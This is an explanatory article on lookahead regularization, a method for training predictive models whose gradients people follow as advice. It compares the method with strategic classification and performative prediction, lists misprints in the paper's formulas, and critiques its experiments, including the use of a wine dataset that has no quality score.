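# Lookahead Regularization: Training Predictors That Anticipate How People Will Act on Them

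## The problem: people treat predictions as advice

Lookahead regularization is a method for training a predictive model that people will also use as a guide to what they should change. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Rosenfeld, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for organizations, such as hospitals and lenders, that publish a model and then have little control over how the public interprets it. For example, the Mayo Clinic offers an online calculator of heart disease risk, and users can change their answers to see how the estimated risk changes.

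The paper's leading example is a patient who consults a linear model of heart attack risk. The model has a negative coefficient for alcohol consumption, so predicted risk falls as drinking rises, and the patient concludes that a daily glass of red wine would be good for the heart. According to the paper, people have often given this advice based on correlations, despite a clear lack of experimental support. Moderate drinkers may be richer or healthier to begin with. In that case, the model predicts their risk well but doesn't help a patient decide whether to start drinking.

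Reviewer 3 of *From Predictions to Decisions* (2020) at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, found its wine example weak. The reviewer suggested a well-known pneumonia model instead, in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively. That is a striking case of a misleading coefficient, but the wine example, which stayed in the paper, fits the problem better because people do start drinking wine on a model's advice, while nobody would try to develop asthma.

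### Why accuracy does not settle the advice

Some notation helps here. Let x stand for a person's features, the recorded facts about them, and y for the outcome, with higher y always better. (Heart attack risk thus becomes heart health, and the coefficient on wine turns positive.) A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each weight, or coefficient, is the amount the prediction changes when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The gradient, ∇f(x), collects these rates of change at a given x and points in the direction in which the prediction increases fastest. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, so everyone gets the same advice. In a nonlinear model, the gradient can vary with x, so different people can get different advice.

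The usual measure of accuracy for such models is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 give an RMSE of about 2.4, above their average of 2, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

Suppose that in a set of health records, each person's weekly glasses of wine, x₁, equal their weekly hours of exercise, x₂, and that only exercise affects the outcome, with y = 2x₂. The models f(x) = 2x₂ and f(x) = 2x₁ both fit the records perfectly. Now suppose a person with one glass, one hour and an outcome of 2 changes their habits by half the model's gradient. Under the exercise model, they go to two hours and their outcome rises to 4. Under the wine model, they go to two glasses and the prediction rises to 4, but their outcome stays at 2. No test on records like these could reveal the wine model's error, because nobody in them drinks two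 glasses and exercises for one hour. Real features seldom match exactly, but when they are strongly correlated, many sets of coefficients still give nearly the same RMSE.

Trouble can also arise with a single feature. Outcomes may improve as the feature increases, up to a point, and then get worse. If nearly all the records lie on the rising side, an accurate model slopes upward, and a person who relies on it to keep increasing the feature can go past the peak. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this example to explain their method. Models that fit the data equally well can behave very differently outside its range, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

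### The proposal

Rosenfeld and colleagues address this through model selection. If several models predict about equally well, training should pick one whose advice is likely to help. They use regularization, which adds a penalty to the training error to favour some models over others. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes large coefficients. They instead penalize a model when they cannot be confident that its advice will improve outcomes. They assume that a person takes a step of fixed size η along the gradient, changing mutable features such as diet but not fixed ones such as height. A separate uncertainty model supplies a prediction interval, a range that should contain the new outcome with a chosen probability τ. The penalty applies when the bottom of that range falls below the person's present outcome. The method also assumes that people's actions don't change the link between features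 and outcomes, which rules out unobserved confounders. If the records omit whatever really protects wine drinkers, the method won't correct the red wine mistake.

The method is meant for people who interact with a transparent model only once, such as first-time mortgage buyers or people who look up a medical risk calculator. It treats these users the same whether they follow the model because they care only about the prediction, as with a loan decision, or because they take the model for a fair description of how the world works, as with the heart patient.

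Rosenfeld and colleagues posted the preprint on 20 June 2020. It then appeared as a contributed talk by Rosenfeld, Ravindranath and Parkes at a workshop on incentives during that July's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and NeurIPS published the final version later in the year. (The 2019 *Lookahead Optimizer*, a procedure for updating a model's weights during training, is unrelated.) In the early version, a doctor reads the risk model and recommends the wine, while in the published one the patient draws the conclusion alone, from a model that its owner has "deployed transparently". This change matters somewhat because a member of the public with a web calculator probably will not consult a proper causal study, as a doctor could.

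### One loan applicant, three objectives

Other researchers had already studied what happens when people react to a model. Their answers differ mainly in what the model's designer is trying to achieve. For example, suppose a bank publishes its lending model, and an applicant with five open credit lines wants a loan.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the encounter as a game in two moves. The bank publishes a classifier f, which returns +1 for accept and −1 for reject. The applicant then replaces her features x with Δ(x), the version that earns the best verdict after subtracting the cost c of making the change. The bank's objective is accuracy once she has done so:

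maximize over f: Pr[ f(Δ(x)) = h(x) ], where Δ(x) is the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here h(x) is the correct decision for the applicant before she changes anything. Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2 units to her, so she will act only if the cost is below 2. Suppose that good borrowers are those with at most four credit lines, and that closing a line costs 0.8. If the bank accepts anyone with four or fewer, an applicant with five closes one and gets a loan she should not have. A bank that anticipates this accepts only applicants with two or fewer. Good borrowers with three or four lines then close enough to qualify and get their loans. The applicant with five would have to close three, at a cost of 2.4, so she closes none and the bank makes no mistakes.

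The bank's objective leaves out what the good borrowers spent on closing accounts they could safely have kept. It also ignores the possibility that closing credit lines makes someone a safer borrower, because h depends only on the original x. The assumption that changing x doesn't change the true outcome suits the authors' own example, parents who fill an attic with unread books because the number of books at home predicts success at school, but it fits many other cases badly. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) argue in *Causal Strategic Classification* that it rarely holds in reality. By 2020, several groups were already studying how a classifier might encourage real improvement.

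Performative prediction is more general. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the data that result when an institution deploys a model with parameters θ, whatever the mechanism. Applicants may change their features, or the bank's own decisions may change how well they repay. With ℓ as the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a case z, a performatively optimal model solves

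minimize over θ: E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

The authors also define a weaker goal, performative stability. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it has itself brought about:

E[ ℓ(z; θ) ] ≤ E[ ℓ(z; θ̃) ] for every θ̃, with z drawn from D(θ) on both sides

A bank with a stable model can retrain on fresh data and get the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the new data never give the bank a reason to change its model, though a better one may exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, where D(θ), the data that follow from using model θ, are the data after every applicant has made her best move. The general theory doesn't need to model what applicants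 want. It relies instead on the data shifting smoothly as the model changes, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out.

A model can be accurate on the data it induces and still work against the applicant. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, which can be recast as a lending example. Let a favourable or unfavourable sign on the applicant's record be X = +1 or −1. The bank predicts a repayment probability of ½ + θX and sets interest rates accordingly. Cheaper credit is easier to repay, so the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. With squared error as the loss, their formulas give θ = μ for a model that ignores its own influence, μ/(1 − ε) for the stable model and μ/(1 − 2ε) for the optimal one. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, θ is 0.2, 0.222 and 0.25, and applicants with the unfavourable sign repay 28.0%,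 27.8% and 27.5% of the time. The optimal model has the smallest error of the three, partly because it makes weak borrowers slightly less likely to repay, and outcomes are easier to predict when their probability is further from ½. Borrowers with the favourable sign become more likely to repay by the same amount. The shifts are tiny with these numbers, but they show that an objective built on squared error does not favour repayment over default.

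For Rosenfeld and colleagues, the bank should predict well for applicants as they come in, and those who then act on the model should end up better off:

minimize over f: E[ (f(x) − y)² ] + λ · E[ 1{ Pr(y′ ≥ y) < τ } ]

Both averages are over the original data. The bracket 1{…} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, y′ is the outcome after the applicant moves from x to x′, and λ sets how much weight the bank gives the advice. Suppose y now measures how reliably the applicant repays, and the bank can predict it about equally well from her credit lines or her monthly savings. If saving more improves repayment but closing accounts doesn't, a model that relies on credit lines incurs the penalty while one that relies on savings avoids it, provided the uncertainty model can distinguish the two cases.

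This objective also has gaps. It does not include f's accuracy on the applicant after she has changed, which is what strategic classification and performative prediction measure. A bank that used the model again on her new profile might misjudge her. The objective accounts for what she gives up to make the change only by fixing the size of her step, and it does not cover what happens once the bank retrains on the changed population.

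### How new was it?

Reviewer 3 thought the method had a lot in common with performative prediction and doubted that it was "a novel leap forward", particularly given its strong assumptions. Reviewer 3 also criticized the authors for leaving out the paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Reviewer 2, who was otherwise enthusiastic, suggested adding the same reference. The other two reviewers said they did not know the related literature well, so Reviewer 3's doubt about novelty deserves more weight than one opinion out of four normally would. But saying the paper was omitted was too strong, because the June preprint by Rosenfeld and colleagues did cite it in passing.

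In the published version, Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish their work from performative prediction. They write that performative prediction studies the equilibrium of repeated retraining and trains only for accuracy, so the outcomes of people's decisions "can be arbitrarily bad". They study a one-time interaction and the tradeoff between accuracy on the original data and outcomes after people act. They add that their method also suits models that their owners retrain only occasionally, if the decisions people make in between have real consequences.

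The point about timing is the weaker of the two in this reply. Stability does concern retraining, but performative optimality concerns a single deployment and the response to it. Reviewer 3 was also right that the methods overlap. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, each applicant shifts her changeable features by a fixed multiple of the model's coefficients, in the direction that lowers her predicted chance of default. Lookahead regularization uses the same gradient step when the score is linear. The difference is that the simulation leaves her true outcome unchanged.

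The point about outcomes is stronger, although the general theory doesn't require ℓ to measure accuracy. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, observe that a loss of 1 − y would ignore the prediction and reward good outcomes. *Performative Power* (2022) likewise applies the distinction between learning from data and steering people to objectives of any kind. If each record held a person's situation both before and after acting, one could write the lookahead objective as a performative risk. The two proposals still differ because Perdomo and colleagues generally take D(θ) to be unknown and learn about it through retraining, while Rosenfeld and colleagues try to foresee the response before anyone has acted, which requires a causal assumption and an assumed step size.

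The paper adds a new objective to a problem others had recently formalized, so "leap" was perhaps the wrong standard for it. The objective did fill a gap, and Perdomo, one of the founders of performative prediction, later described a very similar one. He and Kim wrote in 2022 that existing solution concepts left unresolved the tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones. Their remedy is a single predictor from which a decision-maker can derive good decisions for many objectives, but it covers only cases where a prediction changes the outcome and does not change the person's features. It therefore does not cover the applicant who closes her credit lines or the patient who takes up wine.

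## How to train a model with lookahead regularization

Training starts from ordinary records of features and outcomes and produces one published model, f. Two other models are used only during training. The uncertainty model, g, estimates how bad people's outcomes could be after they act. The propensity model, h, supplies weights that make the original records resemble people after they act. Before training, the designer has to decide which features people can change and how strongly they will respond to f.

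### Predicting what people will do

Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that a person who consults f moves from x to

x′ = x + ηΓ(∇f(x))

Γ is a mask that keeps the gradient's entries for mutable features and sets the rest to zero. Suppose f is linear, with a slope of 0.5 for exercise and 0.2 for height, and η = 2. Then everyone, including people who already exercise a lot, adds one unit of exercise and stays the same height.

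The NeurIPS meta-reviewer objected that the designer must know Γ, which assumes a causal model is available. Rosenfeld and colleagues write in a footnote to the published paper that Γ only specifies which features people can change. They are right about Γ, since people can drink more wine whether or not it helps the heart, and Γ contains no information about whether it does. The causal assumption comes later, with covariate shift.

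The step size η sets how strongly people respond to the gradient. The distance they move is η times the size of the gradient, so doubling every coefficient doubles every move. Recording weight in grams instead of kilograms shrinks its coefficient by a factor of 1,000 and the real change in weight by a factor of a million, so it makes sense to put all features on a common scale before choosing η.

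Reviewer 1 asked how to choose η in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues replied that an organization that has observed how people changed their features can search for the single value of η that best fits those changes. This works only if people respond to the new model as strongly as they did to the old one, and an organization publishing its first model has no such data. The published paper suggests that an expert could set η in that case, much as other researchers choose a cost function.

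Rosenfeld and colleagues chose the gradient step over the cost-based response of strategic classification mostly because it is easier to compute. The gradient step describes someone who looks only at the local slopes of f and follows them. The method also works with any other differentiable response, meaning one where x′ changes smoothly as f changes.

### From average improvement to a usable penalty

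Nobody has acted on f while it is still in training, so the data contain no y′ and the designer must estimate it. The simplest approach would take f's own prediction at x′ and reward the average improvement:

minimize over f: E[ (f(x) − y)² ] − λ · E[ f(x′) − y ]

Using f itself to estimate y′ fails badly. When f is linear, moving from x to x′ always raises the prediction, by η times the sum of the squared coefficients on the mutable features. The estimated gain is therefore positive even if the real outcome does not improve, and training can increase it by making the coefficients larger. In the earlier wine example, where f(x) = 2x₁ and η = ½, the prediction rose by ½ × 2² = 2 while the real outcome did not change. If f is a flexible model, training can also raise its predictions where records are scarce with little loss of accuracy, because the data barely constrain f there. Rosenfeld and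 colleagues therefore estimate y′ with a separate model, g, whose parameters stay fixed while training adjusts f.

The average outcome can also improve while many people are harmed. A change that raises the outcome by 3 for 60% of people and lowers it by 2 for the other 40% has an average gain of 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues think relying on the average is unsafe for matters such as heart attack risk, so their objective penalizes f whenever P(y′ ≥ y) is below τ.

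That probability is unknown, so training checks instead whether ℓ′, the lower end of g's interval at x′, falls below y. A yes-or-no penalty is still hard to train on. Small adjustments to f usually leave it unchanged, which gives gradient methods no direction to follow. The final version measures the size of the shortfall:

minimize over f: Σ (f(x) − y)² + λ · Σ max{0, y − ℓ′}

Both sums run over the training records. The penalty falls to zero once ℓ′ reaches y, and it offers no reward for going further.

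In this example, one person exercises two hours a week (x = 2) and has a heart health score of 5 (y = 5), and η = 2. During training, we choose between a model with a slope of 1.5 and one with a slope of 0.5.

| | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the prediction | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Hours after the decision, x′ | 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5 | 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 |
| Lower end of the interval, ℓ′ | 4.2 | 5.3 |
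| Penalty, max{0, 5 − ℓ′} | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total with λ = 4 | 0.25 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.45 | 1.0 |

The steeper model predicts better, but a person who acts on it would move to five hours, where the score could plausibly drop to 4.2. With λ = 4, the gentler model has a much lower total. The two totals are equal when 0.25 + 0.8λ = 1, which gives λ ≈ 0.94. Below that value, training selects the steeper model.

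### Weighting the records

The method now depends on ℓ′, which g has to estimate for people who have changed their features, using records of people who have not. This is possible under the assumption of covariate shift, which means that the distribution of features changes from p(x) to p′(x) while p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes for people with given features, stays the same. For example, someone who goes from two hours of exercise to three because of the model then has the same range of likely outcomes as someone similar who always exercised for three hours. Average outcomes can still rise, because more people end up with favourable features.

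If p(y|x) never changes, it may seem odd that g needs any adjustment. A perfectly flexible g with unlimited data would not. But a simple g, such as a straight line, can't fit well everywhere, and the designer wants it to fit well where people will end up. Weights achieve this by making some records count for more than others. For any loss L, such as g's error on a record, the average after people act is

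E′[L] = ∫∫ L · p(y|x) · p′(x) dy dx = ∫∫ L · [p′(x)/p(x)] · p(y|x) · p(x) dy dx = E[w(x) · L], with w(x) = p′(x)/p(x)

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x). Covariate shift is what allows the same p(y|x) to appear on both sides.

Suppose that 80 of 100 people in the records walk little and 20 walk a lot, and that after they act on the model, 20 will walk little and 80 will walk a lot. Records of people who walk a lot get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the others get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted records then match the later population, with 80 × 0.25 = 20 people who walk little and 20 × 4 = 80 who walk a lot.

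With many features, estimating p(x) and p′(x) separately is difficult. In *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) showed how to get the ratio p′(x)/p(x) from a classifier instead. The designer pools the original and shifted points and trains a model to tell which set a point came from. If the model gives a point a 0.8 probability of being shifted, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the point's weight is 4. Rosenfeld and colleagues use logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds as a linear function h(x), so the weight is e^h(x). When the two sets differ in size, Bickel and colleagues multiply the odds by the ratio of original to shifted points. Lookahead regularization doesn't need this correction because it creates one shifted point per record.

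Bickel and colleagues also warned that fitting the weights first and the main model afterwards will not generally find the best combination of the two. Their main proposal fits both together, but they offer a two-stage version as an approximation that works with nearly any classifier. Lookahead regularization also works in stages, fitting h before g.

The weights can't make up for missing records. As Bickel and colleagues point out, the formula holds only if the original data cover every region the shifted data reach, since otherwise the denominator p(x) is zero. Problems start well before p(x) reaches zero, when a few records carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 31 for the 100 walkers above. For 100 records of a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, moving everyone by one standard deviation reduces the effective sample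 size to about 37, and moving them by two reduces it to about 2, so a large η can leave g with almost no data to learn from.

### Fitting the uncertainty model

A designer can't train g only to produce intervals that contain as many outcomes as possible, because infinitely wide intervals would contain them all. Rosenfeld and colleagues use two established methods that avoid this problem.

Bootstrapping trains k sub-models, each on a random resample of the records, and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If their predictions at x′ have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the lower end of the interval is μ − zσ, where z is about 1.64 for 95% confidence on one side. The more familiar 1.96 leaves only 2.5% below the interval, which is stricter than τ = 0.95 requires. In the exercise example, suppose the sub-models average 6.5 at five hours with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 5.8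 at three hours with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lower ends are then 4.2 and 5.3, as in the table. Five hours has the higher average, so a penalty based on averages would not have penalized the steeper model.

A variant keeps the original features and creates new outcomes for each sub-model by adding randomly drawn prediction errors to the fitted values. The sub-models in both versions use the propensity weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues also shrink each resample to the effective sample size, so that the sub-models disagree more when few records resemble the people who have acted.

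Quantile regression estimates the lower end directly. For τ = 0.95, ℓ should be the 5% quantile, the value that 5% of outcomes fall below. Writing r = y − ℓ for the gap between a recorded outcome and the estimate, training minimizes the weighted sum of

max{ (0.05 − 1) · r, 0.05 · r }

The loss per unit of distance is 0.95 when the outcome is below the estimate and 0.05 when it is above. The total loss is smallest when about 19 times as much weight lies above the estimate as below it, which puts 5% of the weight below.

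The two methods measure different things, which affects what τ means. Given 10,000 records, bootstrapped sub-models may agree closely on the average outcome for people with certain features, even if individual outcomes vary widely around it. Their interval will then be narrow, and far more than 5% of people may fall below it. Quantile regression captures that variation, but a straight-line quantile continues past the edge of the data with no extra allowance for the lack of records there. Rosenfeld and colleagues want g to reflect both kinds of uncertainty, and neither method does so alone. Reviewer 2 of the paper asked for a fuller appraisal of the choice of method.

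The penalty discourages risky moves, as intended, but because it compares a cautious estimate with a recorded outcome, it also discourages leaving people where they are. Among people who change nothing, so that x′ = x, about 95% have outcomes above the 5% quantile for their features, so with quantile regression nearly all of them add to the penalty. The penalty therefore keeps pushing people towards features where the cautious estimate is higher.

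### Alternating between the three models

Training f requires intervals from g, training g requires weights from h, and training h requires the shifted points that f produces. Rosenfeld and colleagues deal with this circle by training one model at a time while holding the others fixed. The pseudocode in the preprint's appendix runs as follows:

1. Train f for accuracy alone.
2. Compute x′ for every record, using the current f.
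3. Train h to distinguish the original points from the shifted ones, and set w = e^h(x).
4. Train g on the original records with weights w.
5. Retrain f on its squared error plus λ times the penalty, keeping g fixed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for T rounds and return the last f.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used 5 rounds for their synthetic data and 10 for their real data. For the real data, they first trained f for 1,000 passes through the records, then for 100 more in each round.

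Each adjustment to f in step 5 changes where people go, so training recomputes x′ from step 2 and evaluates g again at the new points. The calculation has to include how a change in f alters f's gradient, then x′, then ℓ′. This requires g to be differentiable and f to be twice differentiable, which rules out decision trees because their predictions change in jumps.

If f is linear, raising the coefficient of a mutable feature by a small amount moves everyone η times that amount further along the feature. If this move raises ℓ′ for people who still fall short, the penalty shrinks, so training increases the coefficient. If it lowers ℓ′, training reduces the coefficient and can reverse its sign. The penalty does not directly affect the coefficients of immutable features, which change only to recover some of the accuracy lost through the other changes.

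One weakness of the schedule is that g is always one round behind f. Its weights are based on where the previous f would have moved people, and the new f may move them somewhere else. This hardly matters if f changes little between rounds, so a designer should check that the shifted points have settled before using the last model.

### Misprints to correct in code

Several formulas in the paper are wrong as printed, and implementing some of them would reverse or disable the method. The first three errors in the table appear in the published paper, and the others appear in the preprint's appendix. As before, r is the recorded outcome minus the estimate.

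| Formula | As printed | Correct form | Effect of the misprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-improvement objective | + λ · E[f(x′) − y] | − λ · E[f(x′) − y] | Training favours models that predict worse outcomes after people act |
| Propensity weights, e^h(x) | h(x) is a probability | h(x) is the log of the odds | Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give weights of 1.2 and 2.2 instead of 0.25 and 4 |
| Interval ends in quantile regression | lower end at τ, upper end at 1 − τ | lower end at 1 − τ, upper end at τ | With τ = 0.95, the lower end is the 95% quantile and risky advice escapes the penalty |
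| Loss for a τ-quantile | max{(1 − τ)r, τr} | max{(τ − 1)r, τr} | The loss has no minimum |
| Standard deviation of sub-models | average squared deviation | its square root | A spread of 0.3 becomes 0.09 |
| New outcomes in the bootstrap variant | recorded outcome plus a random error | fitted value plus a random error | The noise counts twice |
| Effective sample size | mean(w)/var(w) | (Σw)²/Σw² | Equal weights lead to division by zero |

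The appendix's formula for training h makes sense only if h is a log-odds score, which settles the second point. Rosenfeld and colleagues have also released their code as Python notebooks, so an implementer can compare the formulas with the code.

### Cost and guarantees

Reviewer 1 also asked how much computation the extra penalty and the alternating rounds require. The response to the review covered linear models. For each record, the penalty requires a gradient and the lower end of the interval. The gradient takes about as many operations as there are features, and the lower end takes that many for each sub-model. With 13 features and 20 bootstrapped sub-models, the total is roughly 13 + 260 = 273 operations, against 13 for a plain prediction. Quantile regression needs only one model for the lower end, so the total falls to 26. Each round also retrains g and h. This is manageable with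 a few hundred records but could become a burden with large nonlinear models.

Reviewer 1 also suggested some theoretical analysis, such as upper bounds on people's actions. The author reply did not address this, and the published paper does not prove that the rounds converge or that a share τ of people will improve. The guarantee about τ could not hold in general, even with a perfect g, because the objective lets training trade τ against accuracy at a rate set by λ. In the exercise example, with λ at 0.5, training chooses the steeper model and its risky advice, even though g places the lower end of the interval correctly.

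## What the experiments found

Rosenfeld and colleagues ran three experiments, using a simulated curve, data on Italian wines and data on diabetes patients. They simulated each decision with the gradient step from the previous section, then computed the outcome from a ground-truth function, y′ = f*(x′). No real person saw the models or changed anything because of them. They measured accuracy with RMSE, and advice with the improvement rate (the share of cases with y′ > y) and the improvement magnitude (the average of y′ − y).

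### Outcomes computed from f*

For the simulated curve, f* is the formula that generated the data. Nobody knows the true function for the wines or the patients, so Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted f* to all the records and trained the published model on only a subset, which they call the active set. They also made f* more flexible than f and g, so that neither could simply reproduce it.

Reviewer 4 doubted the results because access to f* was "too unrealistic", but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. The method doesn't need f* for training, but the worry about bias is sound. If wine drinkers in a set of health records are healthier because they are richer, an f* fitted to those records will probably predict that wine improves health, and a model that recommends wine will do well in the test. Computing y′ from f* assumes covariate shift, which is also the method's main assumption,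 so these experiments can show how well the method works if that assumption is true but can't test the assumption itself.

Rosenfeld and colleagues warn against drawing specific conclusions from the wine and diabetes results. They say a misspecified f* could lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes, and that they used the two datasets for "purely illustrative purposes".

Reviewer 4 also asked for the same set-up in every experiment. The three differ in nearly every respect:

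| | Simulated curve | Wine | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 25 | 178 | 442 |
| f* | The true curve | Quadratic in each feature | Sum of flexible curves, one per feature |
| Published model f | Quadratic | Linear | Linear, then quadratic |
| Confidence τ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Step size η | 0.75, 1.25, 3.5 | 0.5 or 2 | 5 |
| Active set | All records | About 30%, chosen unevenly | Random sample |

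### The simulated curve

The first experiment has a single feature. The outcome rises to a peak and then falls:

f*(x) = −0.8x² + 0.5x + 0.1

Rosenfeld and colleagues give this formula in the preprint's appendix. (The main text has the simpler −x², which fits the reported results less well.) They drew 25 points centred on x = −0.8, well to the left of the peak at x = 0.31, and added random noise to the outcomes. The published model was also quadratic, so with enough data it could have matched the curve exactly. The appendix reports these results:

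| η | Model | RMSE | Improvement rate | Improvement magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Baseline | 0.349 | 0.857 | 1.109 |
| 0.75 | Lookahead | 0.351 | 0.857 | 1.108 |
| 1.25 | Baseline | 0.342 | 0.143 | −0.261 |
| 1.25 | Lookahead | 0.424 | 0.714 | 1.065 |
| 3.5 | Baseline | 0.342 | 0 | −35.13 |
| 3.5 | Lookahead | 0.675 | 0.571 | 0.604 |

With the small step, the two models perform almost identically. With the middle step, the baseline's advice slightly worsens outcomes on average, while lookahead's improves them a lot. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the largest step as a case where regularization also fails. Lookahead still avoids disastrous outcomes there, but only 57% of cases improve, and its RMSE is almost double the baseline's.

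Every rate in the table is a multiple of one seventh, which implies that the test set had seven points. Lookahead's 0.714 would then be five out of seven, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 29% to 96%. The baseline's RMSE changes slightly between conditions even though the baseline never uses η, so either the sample or the training run must have differed. Because the data are simulated, the experiment could easily have been repeated hundreds of times, which would have made the table more convincing.

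### How much of the harm is overshooting

The baseline predicts poorly on the far side of the peak and leads people there, but some arithmetic shows that this explains only part of the results in the table.

The slope of f* at any point is 1.6 times the distance d to the peak. A person who follows the true slope therefore moves 1.6ηd towards the peak and ends up at a distance of |1 − 1.6η|d from it. The average gain is 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 1.6η)²] times the average of d², which is about 1.49 if the 0.5 that the appendix gives for the spread of x is a standard deviation. For a model that matches f* perfectly, this gives:

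| η | Distance from the peak afterwards | Outcome for a person who starts at x = −0.8 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.2d | from −0.81 to 0.14 | 1.14 |
| 1.25 | d | from −0.81 to −0.81 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4.6d | from −0.81 to −20.77 | −24.0 |

At η = 1.25, people jump over the peak and land equally far from it on the other side, so even a perfect predictor would not improve their outcomes. Lookahead's average gain was 1.33 higher than the baseline's and about 1.07 higher than a perfect predictor's would have been. At η = 3.5, people would lose about 24 on average with a perfect predictor, roughly two thirds of the 35 they lost with the baseline. These shares are rough because there are only seven test points, but most of what lookahead corrects here is overshooting.

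The correction also explains the loss of accuracy. At η = 1.25, a person improves only if the model's slope at their position is flatter than the true one, and a model with exactly half the true slope would move everyone to the peak. Lookahead therefore has to misstate the curve to shorten people's steps, which makes its RMSE 24% higher than the baseline's. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe this loss as small. An organization could avoid it by publishing the accurate curve and advising people to go half as far, provided they followed the advice. People with an online calculator might not need the advice, since they could enter their planned new value and see that the accurate model predicts no gain. The overshooting happens only when people follow the slope at their current position without checking the prediction for their new one.

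The same curve shows why the choice of η matters. Suppose a designer flattens the model so that everyone would land on the peak at the assumed step size, but people respond r times as strongly as assumed. They then get a share 1 − (1 − r)² of the possible gain. That share is 75% at half or one and a half times the assumed response and zero at twice the assumed response. At three times, people lose three times as much as they could have gained. In this example, overestimating people's response can waste the gain but never makes them worse off, while underestimating it can do unlimited harm. The published version of Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper added a sensitivity analysis for a misspecified η to the diabetes experiment, where this calculation is impossible because the true curve is unknown.

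### Wine

The wine data have 178 records and 13 chemical features. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the task as predicting and improving quality. They report that quality has a roughly linear relationship with most features, but a U-shaped or inverted-U relationship with alcohol and malic acid. They chose the active set unevenly, using cut-offs on these two features, to make the problem harder. The active set held about 30% of the wines, and a quarter of those were kept for testing. That leaves about 13 wines for testing and about 40 for training a model with 14 coefficients.

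Both the baseline and lookahead use a linear f. The baseline is ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients by an amount set by α, while lookahead adds the penalty with weight λ. When α and λ are both zero, the two models are identical. Rosenfeld and colleagues varied α and λ and plotted RMSE against average improvement, giving a frontier curve for each method.

When all 13 features are mutable, the baseline already gives fairly good advice because it recovers the most important linear coefficients of f*. More shrinkage makes the advice less useful, since smaller coefficients mean smaller moves. With lookahead, a higher λ enlarges the coefficients, improves outcomes further and raises RMSE.

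Part of this gain comes from winemakers making larger changes, and the test doesn't measure the effort they take. To check whether size alone explained the gain, Rosenfeld and colleagues multiplied the coefficients of the most accurate baseline by a constant, which makes the changes larger without altering their direction. Lookahead reached the same improvement with less loss of accuracy, so it must have changed the direction of the advice as well as its size.

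The case for lookahead is stronger when only some features are mutable. With the most accurate baseline, wines then get slightly worse on average, and only about 40% of them improve. As λ increases, the share that improves rises quickly to 100%, with little or no loss of accuracy. Moderate values of λ improve accuracy, which is plausible because an unpenalized model with 14 coefficients will overfit so few training records. Lookahead also does better than the baseline on both measures when it uses the amount of ridge shrinkage that works best for the baseline.

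Rosenfeld and colleagues also plotted how the coefficients change as λ grows. Those of the mutable features change a lot, and some reverse sign, which turns advice to use more of something into advice to use less. The coefficients of the immutable features change only slightly.

It is not clear how training determined which signs to reverse. The uncertainty model consisted of 20 linear sub-models, none of which can represent a peak. The information must have come from disagreement between the sub-models or from the propensity weights, which give more influence to records that resemble the wines after they change. An experiment without the weights would help distinguish these explanations, but the main text doesn't report one.

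The jump from 40% to 100% is also less impressive than it looks. The test included about 13 wines, so 40% is roughly five of them. A linear f gives every wine the same advice. If f* were also linear in the mutable features, every wine would gain or lose by the same amount, and the rate would be either 0% or 100%. The wines' gains differ only because f* has some curvature, so a modest change in the shared advice can move nearly all of them from a loss to a gain.

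It is also unclear what the rate compares. The formula uses the recorded outcome y, but f* has an RMSE of 0.2 against recorded outcomes, while the plotted improvements in this setting stay below about 0.08. With errors that large, roughly a third of wines would have a recorded outcome above their new f* value, even if f* rose for every wine. A rate of 100% therefore suggests that the experiment compared f*(x′) with f*(x), which would remove the noise from both sides and make the advice look more reliable than it would to someone who observed real outcomes.

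### The wine data contain no quality score

A more basic problem is that Rosenfeld and colleagues almost certainly used a code for grape variety as y, their measure of wine quality. According to the documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Wine* (1991), the dataset's 178 records and 13 features come from a chemical analysis meant to determine the origin of wines from one region of Italy. The target is which of three grape varieties each wine was made from, coded 1 to 3, and there is no quality score. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that y lies between 0 and 3, which fits these codes.

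If so, "higher is better" has no meaning in this experiment, and an improvement of 0.08 means a wine has moved 8% of the way from one variety's code to the next. A winemaker can't turn one grape into another by adjusting the malic acid. The experiment still works as an exercise in optimization, because f* is a function and lookahead found better directions on it than the baseline did. But it provides no evidence about making better wine or about any other decision a person might make.

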